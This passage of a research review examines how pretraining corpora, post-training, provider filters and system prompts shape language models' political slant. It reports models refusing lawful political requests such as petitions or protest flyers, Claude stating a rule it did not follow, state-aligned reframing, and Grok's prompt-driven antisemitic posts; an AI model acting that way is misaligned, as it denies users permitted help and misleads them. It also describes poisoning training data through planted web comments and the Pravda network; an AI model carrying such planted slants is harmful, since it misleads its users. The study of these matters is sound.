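A model's correlation with its corpus can be significant and its correlation with the public insignificant even when the two hardly differ. The researchers therefore used the Williams test, which checks whether two correlations involving the same model differ. For both versions of OLMo, the correlation with Dolma was significantly stronger than the one with the public or with either party's supporters. This makes it less likely that OLMo matches its corpus only because both match American opinion. It doesn't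 rule out other common causes, such as the views of the educated people who write much of the web.

The remaining models fit less neatly:

- GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other corpora better than it matched the public. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so this may only show that large web corpora resemble one another.
- Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats. The difference was not significant. The researchers had also used this model to rate the documents in the corpora, so any slant of its own could have made the match look closer.
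- T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, though this correlation was not significantly stronger than those with the corpora.
- BLOOMZ had no significant correlation with the corpora. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training text in other languages contained a different mix of views.

These correlations are weaker than those that Ceron and colleagues found, but they may be more informative because they rest on four times as many questions and the study tested at least one other explanation. Both studies are weaker evidence than an experiment, but their results are what we would expect if the effects in the experiments also occurred in ordinary pretraining.

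### Text planted to influence models

If training text can change a model's views, people have a reason to publish text for that purpose. That text would have to get through the filters that developers apply to web crawls. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text added by outsiders as comments on public pages would reach a training corpus. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. An attempt on a randomly chosen page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the finished corpus, because most pages don't accept comments and the filters discard most of those that do.

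Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But a campaign would have to attempt every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and other developers' filters may be stricter. The danger may be greater in languages with little text online, where a campaign could supply a larger share of the text. The team suggests that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text and look more closely at sites where anyone can post without an account.

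The best-known suspected attempt to slant models through their training text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suggested that AI models might be their intended audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard tested 15 such claims, and in some of its questions it treated a claim as true or asked the chatbot to write an article spreading it.

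Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged this conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites or similar ones. Most of these references were in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were finding these sites because little else was available, and saw little evidence of successful manipulation.

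Part of the disagreement comes from the questions, since a chatbot is more likely to repeat a false claim when a user asks for it. Both tests are also weak evidence about training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can quote a Pravda page that was never in their training data. Removing the network from search results would fix that at once, whereas removing its influence from a model's parameters could require new training. To find out whether the false claims come from search or training, researchers would have to repeat the questions with web search turned off, or look for the network's articles in open corpora and train models with and without them.

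## Does the language of the question change the answer?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't retrain its models on a different corpus, but they can look for the influence of training text by asking the same question in two languages. A question in Chinese makes a model rely more on what it learned from Chinese text. So if a state has slanted most of the political writing in one language, a model's answers should favour that state more in that language than in others. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted Chinese news changed the model's Chinese answers more than its English ones, which fits this expectation.

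This test can only detect differences between languages. It misses any slant that a model shows equally in all of them.

### Chinese and English answers about China

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp", once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each answer into the other language to get one pair of answers in English and another in Chinese, so raters couldn't tell from the language which prompt had produced which answer. Nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that reflected more positively on its subject. The team registered the design in advance.

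On 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from random guessing.

The researchers then used model judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. For the questions about China, the results were:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
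|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Waight and colleagues note that the gap grows as models get larger. They compared only two pairs of models, which probably differ in more than size, but the comparison gives no evidence that the gap shrinks in larger models.

The models showed no clear preference for the American or British government in either language. But several were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with the judges choosing the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable one between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. Official text could explain this, because Chinese state media defend friendly authoritarian governments as well as their own, whereas ordinary pride in China would not obviously make a model more favourable to North Korea.

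The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party. The team took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a request about Chinese politics. In half of the political requests it examined, users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. A slanted answer can therefore reach readers who don't know a model wrote it.

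### The same test in 37 countries

Spanish and Arabic text comes from many countries, so a slant in either language is hard to connect to one government. For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked the same four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

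In countries with a less free press, answers in the local language were more likely than answers in English to favour the government and institutions. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the local language. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

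The index reflects journalists' safety and economic conditions as well as political control, so a low score doesn't mean that a government scripts the news as China's does. The lowest category includes India as well as Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The researchers got similar results with narrower measures, including how often a government blocks political content online and how far the media can deliver a single political doctrine.

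### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, the team repeated the tests for a companion website with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the site's *Model Audit*, all nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the 38 countries in the international test, including China, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, which means that differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79% of the variation between countries.

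The replication drops any question that a model refused in either language. In the original studies of researchers' own questions, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so a model that refused more often in one language could appear biased towards the other. *Cross-National Audit*, another page of the site, gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The replication's results for DeepSeek therefore leave out about a third of the questions, and these may well be the most sensitive ones.

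Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a slant that appears in both, as it does with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English it called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own term. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* treats each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament and estimates its strength from the judges' choices. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 of beating an average opponent, which means winning about 98% of such comparisons.

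### Taiwan and the Chinese models

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and Traditional Chinese. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring takes Taiwan's side in the dispute. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided phrases such as "inalienable part" of China.

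Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores differ between Chinese and English for only 12. Seven of those did worse in Chinese and five in English. Of the ten American models, six did worse in Chinese, one did worse in English and three scored the same in both. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question.

DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, in the opposite direction. It passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a possible sign of deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. The evidence for this is thin. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 for the difference, using an approximation that is unreliable when only four answers differ. An exact test gives 0.125, which is not significant. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by a single question, one did worse in Chinese, and two failed every question in both languages.

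A larger experiment found that Chinese models followed the party line more often in Chinese. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, put questions on 40 topics about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far material about China displaced the country in question. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". On the ten most affected topics, excluding the answers about Taiwan, the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 was:

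| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The developers' own choices probably matter too, because Qwen should also have changed if Mandarin web text were the whole cause. CEIAS asked each question only once per language, through a service that forwards questions to various hosting companies. These companies may add instructions, so the results may not describe the models themselves. Human raters also did not fully check Claude's scores.

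### What else could explain the gap?

Patriotism could produce part of the correlation with press freedom, because people may write warmly about their own country without any instruction from the state. Models don't favour Norway more in Norwegian than in English, but people could still be equally patriotic everywhere. English answers about Norway are probably positive already, which leaves little room for Norwegian ones to be more so, while English answers about Turkmenistan leave plenty of room. Patriotism can't explain, however, why the GPT models were less favourable to the freest countries in those countries' own languages. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that state scripting adds to whatever slant is already there. None of these studies can measure how much of the gap in commercial models comes from scripts, censorship or sincere patriotism.

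The gap could also come from unusually hostile English text. Waight and colleagues checked this in the 37-country study by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

Another possibility is that models write more positively in Chinese about everything. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found some evidence of this. They gave four models 36,000 writing tasks each, such as drafting a letter or a report, on 60 political issues in English and Chinese. The table shows the percentage of responses that presented only the positive side of an issue:

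| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 29.5 |

For the two American models, the increase on American issues was about half the increase on Chinese issues, so a general difference in tone might explain up to half of the effect. The share is probably smaller, because some of the "US issues" also involve China, such as panda diplomacy and China's cooperation with Russia against the United States. The near-even result for other countries in Waight and colleagues' human ratings is also evidence against a general difference in tone.

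Translation can change a question's meaning, since a word may sound harsher than its nearest equivalent in another language. Using real users' questions only partly reduces the problem, because the researchers still had to translate them into English. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) largely avoids it by converting the same Chinese statements from Traditional to Simplified characters. One open-weight model, Bolt, gave the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic a probability of 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.91 in Simplified. In 740,000 web documents, Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. This difference is a plausible cause of the gap between the two scripts, which translation can't explain.

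In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics, such as immigration and gender, in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved this point by 0.163 units on average, and changing the language moved it by 0.284. Differences in translated wording could therefore explain the whole effect of language only if they mattered much more than synonyms do. The choice of language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, but no language was consistently more conservative than the others. Most of the total variation (88%) was between differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's position.

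Not every study finds a language effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that translating its prompts into Russian, French and Simplified Chinese made only a marginal difference. Its scenarios set two countries against each other, such as the United States and China, so the result may not apply to open questions about one government.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that models adapt to the likely reader. A question in Chinese probably comes from a Chinese speaker, and a model that has learned to please its users may answer accordingly. Ko's comparison of scripts doesn't rule this out, because simplified characters suggest a reader in mainland China. A smaller test by Waight and colleagues, who asked models when children should receive particular vaccines, doesn't rule it out either. Among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, models were more likely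 to give the official local answer if most speakers of the language lived in that country. Text from local health ministries could explain this, but so could adaptation to the reader, since it is sensible to give Croatian parents the Croatian schedule.

The Llama 2 experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. All versions of the model had the same post-training and answered the same Chinese questions, so the differences in their answers must have come from the added text. Researchers could test commercial models by asking questions in English while stating that the user lives in Beijing, or in Simplified Chinese while stating that the user lives in Taipei. If the answers followed the stated location more than the language, adaptation to the reader would be the better explanation.

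Bias in the model judges is a smaller concern. A judge biased toward China has no obvious reason to favor the answer from the Chinese prompt when both answers are in the same language. It might favor text that doesn't read like a translation, but each pair appeared once in each language, so this effect should largely cancel out. Human raters found the same gap for GPT-3.5, and the results of the 37-country study changed little when GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers. But the human raters judged only Chinese and English answers, so the evidence for other languages comes only from model judges.

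## How much of the slant is added after pretraining?

Comparing a model's answers across languages can't reveal a slant that its developer added in every language, so researchers also compare models from different developers. American and Chinese developers both train on English and Chinese text, so if Chinese web text were the only cause of Chinese models' political behaviour, answers should vary more with the language of the question than with the developer's country. If the country matters more, the developers' choices must be part of the cause.

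### Refusals in two languages

Pan and Xu applied this test with their 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations per model. Baidu's Ernie Bot completed fewer conversations and received no English questions.

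When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, as we would expect if Chinese training text contributed to them. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

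To check whether the Chinese models were simply more cautious or less capable, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap between them and the American models narrowed. General caution or lower capability would have affected these questions too.

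Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation having an effect, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain its behaviour. Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

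Refusal is also the political behaviour that models are least likely to learn from web text, since few web pages answer a question with "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", as ChatGLM did. A large difference in refusals between developers' models therefore doesn't rule out that the corpus strongly affects how models describe China when they do answer.

### Changing only the place

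A newer set of experiments avoids comparing developers altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, which set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group refused:

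| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The team also varied whether a request only expressed an opinion or helped to organise other people. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of the first kind and 59.7% of the second. Among requests that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. A model that had only learned official praise of the government would probably not refuse to help the government's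 supporters organise.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly labelled about 95% of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused to classify them.

The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 62 percentage points in English but about 20 in Chinese. If Chinese web text were the main cause, the gap should be larger in Chinese. However, 23% of the Chinese answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals reduced the difference between the languages but did not remove it. The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary.

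These results concern what Chinese models refuse, and they don't establish that these models refuse political requests more often in general. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

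### Information that models have but leave out

A model may say nothing about an event because its corpus contained nothing about it. Researchers can check this with DeepSeek-R1 because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. Only 12 requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases (about 11%), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

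The low refusal rate doesn't contradict the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as refusals. A polite apology that changed the subject would fall into their second group. Their keyword test is crude, since reasoning often begins by repeating the question and an answer can discuss a topic in other words. The test does show that the model had processed the subject before changing it, but not how much information the model had about the event.

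*InfoOps Bench* removes the need for knowledge by putting the facts into the request. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts supporting 50 harmless political statements, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They worded each request in four ways, all in English. The table shows how often some of the models complied:

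| Model | Harmless statements | Criticisms of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Some of the drop may reflect ordinary caution about serious accusations, because GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance also fell, by 18 points. The DeepSeek and Kimi models' compliance fell by 55 to 78 points. Compliance hardly fell for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, so not every Chinese developer's model behaves this way in English. In the CEIAS experiment, an earlier version, GLM-5, brought Chinese political material into its answers far more often in Mandarin than in English, so GLM 5.2's English result may not hold in Mandarin.

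Kimi's provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China with a filter outside the model. These blocks make up roughly a third of the requests that Kimi did not fulfil. They result from neither pretraining nor post-training, but a user sees only that the request failed. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's own parameters as well as to DeepSeek's online service.

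### From refusal to reframing

Yang and colleagues also ran their own tests on nine open-weight models that can interpret images. They showed the models politically sensitive and harmless photographs, or named the subject without a picture, and collected 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it showed "state-aligned framing", meaning that it promoted the Chinese government's account over the documented facts. For example, describing the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade would count as state-aligned framing.

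Because they measured both behaviours in the same models, we can apply the test of language against origin to each:

| Models and language | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models, Chinese prompts | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Seven Chinese models, English prompts | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Two other models, Chinese prompts | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Two other models, English prompts | 1.6% | 3.6% |

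Chinese prompts produced slightly fewer refusals than English ones, but they made state-aligned framing far more common in both Chinese and non-Chinese models. This increase in framing appeared in every model, whether Claude or a second judge, GPT-5.5, rated the answers. The non-Chinese models used such framing about as often in Chinese as the Chinese models did in English. The effect of origin is less certain. Framing was about 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models by Claude's ratings and about 1.6 times by GPT-5.5's, but with only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Language therefore affects framing at least as clearly as the developer's country does, which is the opposite of what Pan and Xu found for refusals.

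The true rates of framing are probably higher, because in a sample of 200, both judges missed more than half of the cases that a majority of three human experts identified. The experts often disagreed with one another, however.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, official framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%. The newer models differ in size and design, and their typical answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase. Alibaba may also have changed its training text. China's standard for generative AI limits both refusals and forbidden content, which gives developers a reason to deliberately replace refusals with official framing, but Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

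An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the explicit refusals but fewer than 5% of the reframed answers. Users also have trouble detecting reframed answers, whereas after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere.

### Which leaders will Western models criticise?

American models also treat governments unequally. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. In March 2026 it asked them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The Board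 sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of these laws applies.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of the other requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. For some of the other models, including those from Google and DeepSeek, the figures in the Board's text conflict with those in one of its tables.

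Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles III on all five attempts. It never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and its responses sometimes included the explanation that it did not target any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, because a model can state a rule it doesn't follow.

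These refusals don't mean that the models prefer repressive governments. When asked for an opinion, they refused equally often for both groups of countries (41%), and when they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but it said no whenever it answered a question about supporting one of the restrictive governments. Models that advised against protesting often mentioned danger and legal risk. Concern for the user's safety could also explain why the American models in Liu and colleagues' experiments refused more requests about China.

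Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. Safety doesn't explain the refusals, because Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its authorities. The model may have learned from web text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, or its post-training may have made it avoid disputes over sovereignty. The study can't separate these causes.

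Company policy is a more likely cause of differences in how readily models give political opinions about anyone. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often declined to give them, while Grok, Llama and DeepSeek almost never did. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it wants to maximise users' control.

### Do the scoring models lean left?

Western post-training could also affect the left-right balance. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. If the reward model favours one side, the assistant may learn to do the same.

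*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The largest model had the strongest preference, although the three also differed in training data and methods.

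People's preferences in the training data could explain this. So the team trained new reward models to distinguish true statements from false ones, using everyday facts, science questions and similar material with the political content removed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models still favoured left-leaning statements. The lean was strong on labour unions and energy, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher. In a simple check, differences in style explained little of the lean.

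The team built these models from Pythia, which was pretrained on the Pile, a corpus that leans left. The preference may therefore have come from pretraining, and later training may only have brought it out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about values in general. If that is right, some of the slant that appears during post-training came from the corpus.

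Post-training seems to move models to the left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that both base models and finished assistants mostly gave left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, but the base models' lean was generally milder. Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, which Fulay and colleagues cite, placed base models further right but also found that they moved left after further training.

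*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual post-training goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless overlap with left-leaning principles. If so, developers could cause the shift without any political intention. The high share of left-leaning text among Olmo 3's example answers fits this argument, but the preference for right-leaning statements on taxes suggests that the effect depends on the issue. Developers can also slant a model deliberately, in either direction. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* included one model designed to lean right and one designed to lean left, and both mostly gave the intended kind of recommendation.

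### Instructions to a finished model

A developer can change a model's political slant without retraining it. Most assistants receive a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

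In May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its system prompts. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. xAI deleted the instruction, apologised, and attributed the behaviour to changes in the instructions, not the underlying model.

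These changes took effect within hours or days, far too quickly for a new corpus to have caused them. The Oversight Board's results for Grok don't reflect such instructions, because the Board used its own neutral system prompt. Outsiders can rarely check the instructions other companies give their models. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against secretly training models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and considers the refusals found by the Oversight Board a different but real problem.

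### How the corpus and later training divide the work

Missing knowledge should come mainly from the corpus, but it explains less of Chinese models' behaviour than we might expect. In Pan and Xu's tests, DeepSeek got about 22% of answers completely wrong, but ChatGLM got only 8% completely wrong, which is no worse than some of the American models. Some of DeepSeek's errors may also reflect deliberate avoidance rather than missing knowledge. Gaps in the corpus probably matter most for local events, where censors deleted the reports before anyone wrote about them in another language, because the best-known taboo subjects in Chinese politics are well documented in English.

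The default tone of an answer depends more on the corpus. American models are more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese, although their developers have no obvious reason to train them that way. Training Llama 2 on additional state news had the same effect. Later training can still strengthen or weaken this tone. In the small models that Graf and colleagues trained from scratch, ordinary post-training removed most of a planted preference.

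Refusal comes mostly from post-training and from filters around the model. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that service, while a refusal built into the parameters remains in every copy of the model, including downloaded copies of open-weight models.

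## How is political lean measured, and where do current models stand?

Tests of political lean usually measure the combined result of a model's corpus, post-training and instructions, which is all that users see. Recent tests mostly show that popular models lean left by American standards, that Google's Gemini gives some of the most balanced answers, and that Grok is now to the right of its competitors on several issues. The measured strength of the lean varies between tests. In one 2026 test, 80% of an OpenAI model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while in another, OpenAI's texts were mostly balanced.

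### Questionnaires that force a choice

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people, usually the Political Compass, whose 62 statements Feng and colleagues also used. The test's makers don't publish their scoring rules, so Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had people and models label the political direction of each statement. Eight models then had to agree or disagree with the statements. When every answer is one or the other, the researchers' formula simplifies to

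score = share of right-leaning statements accepted − share of left-leaning statements accepted

Scores run from −1 (left) to 1 (right). On economic questions, all eight models scored between −0.567 and −0.917. A model would score −0.917 if it accepted every left-leaning statement and one in twelve of the right-leaning ones.

A forced choice can turn a weak preference into a score that extreme. Suppose that a model, when it can answer freely, writes a balanced reply 90% of the time, takes the left-wing side 6% of the time and the right-wing side 4%. If it can only agree or disagree, and always gives the more probable answer, it will take the left-wing side every time and score −1, the same as a committed partisan.

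Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its multiple-choice answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to pick. Their answers also changed depending on how they were forced and how the statements were phrased, and changed again when the models could write freely.

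Newer models may be more consistent. SecurityLab's *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (2026) describes a test in which 16 leading models answered the same political questionnaire dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions hardly affected the results, and 15 of the models consistently came out on the left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed answers miss nuance, but defends the Political Compass as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. However, stable answers to forced questions don't show what a model writes when it has room to explain. The language also matters. In Löhr and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.825 on economics in English but about −0.33 in Czech.

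Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on another forced-choice test, run by the research studio Convovo. Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, for each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

These percentages measure how consistently a model chooses one party, not how extreme its views are. A moderate voter who always supports the same party would reach 100%. Both models chose their usual party somewhat less often in districts where the other party dominates. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). Search results may also have affected the choices, since a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in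 the search results for 39% of Grok's answers.

Questionnaires are more useful for tracking change because researchers can repeat the same questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which seven chatbots took political quizzes. Only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### How wording changes the score

In countries with many parties, researchers can take statements from voting advice applications, the party-matching websites that Ceron and colleagues also used. Each statement comes with the parties' own positions, so researchers can compare a model with a particular party instead of a general idea of left and right.

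In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used this method before the Swedish election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 statements from three popular applications and added ten of their own, covering subjects from wolf hunting to NATO membership. They had six models write about each statement and scored the texts from −2 (complete opposition) to 2 (complete support).

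One of the statements was "Sweden should introduce a third legal gender". If a researcher reworded it as "Sweden should keep only two legal genders", a model whose answers reflected a consistent position on the issue would get the same score with the opposite sign. But a model that agrees with any proposal would get a positive score both times, so it would look progressive with the first wording and conservative with the second.

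The Swedish data include a pair of statements that comes close to this test. The parties that most strongly support repealing the Gender Recognition Act, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats, completely oppose a third legal gender. The models scored as follows:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

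On average, the other five models supported both proposals. If we reverse the sign of the second score and average the two, these models score 0.02, almost exactly neutral, while Grok scores −1.19, which is clearly conservative. A test with only one of the statements would have misjudged the five models in one direction or the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by including both versions of each statement, as Ceron and colleagues did.

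### Ordinary writing tasks

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, but they often ask it to write something. Röttger and colleagues therefore built IssueBench, a collection of 3,916 writing templates based on real users' requests. Bruinsma and colleagues translated 77 of these into Swedish, including templates for essays, speeches, policy briefs and social media posts.

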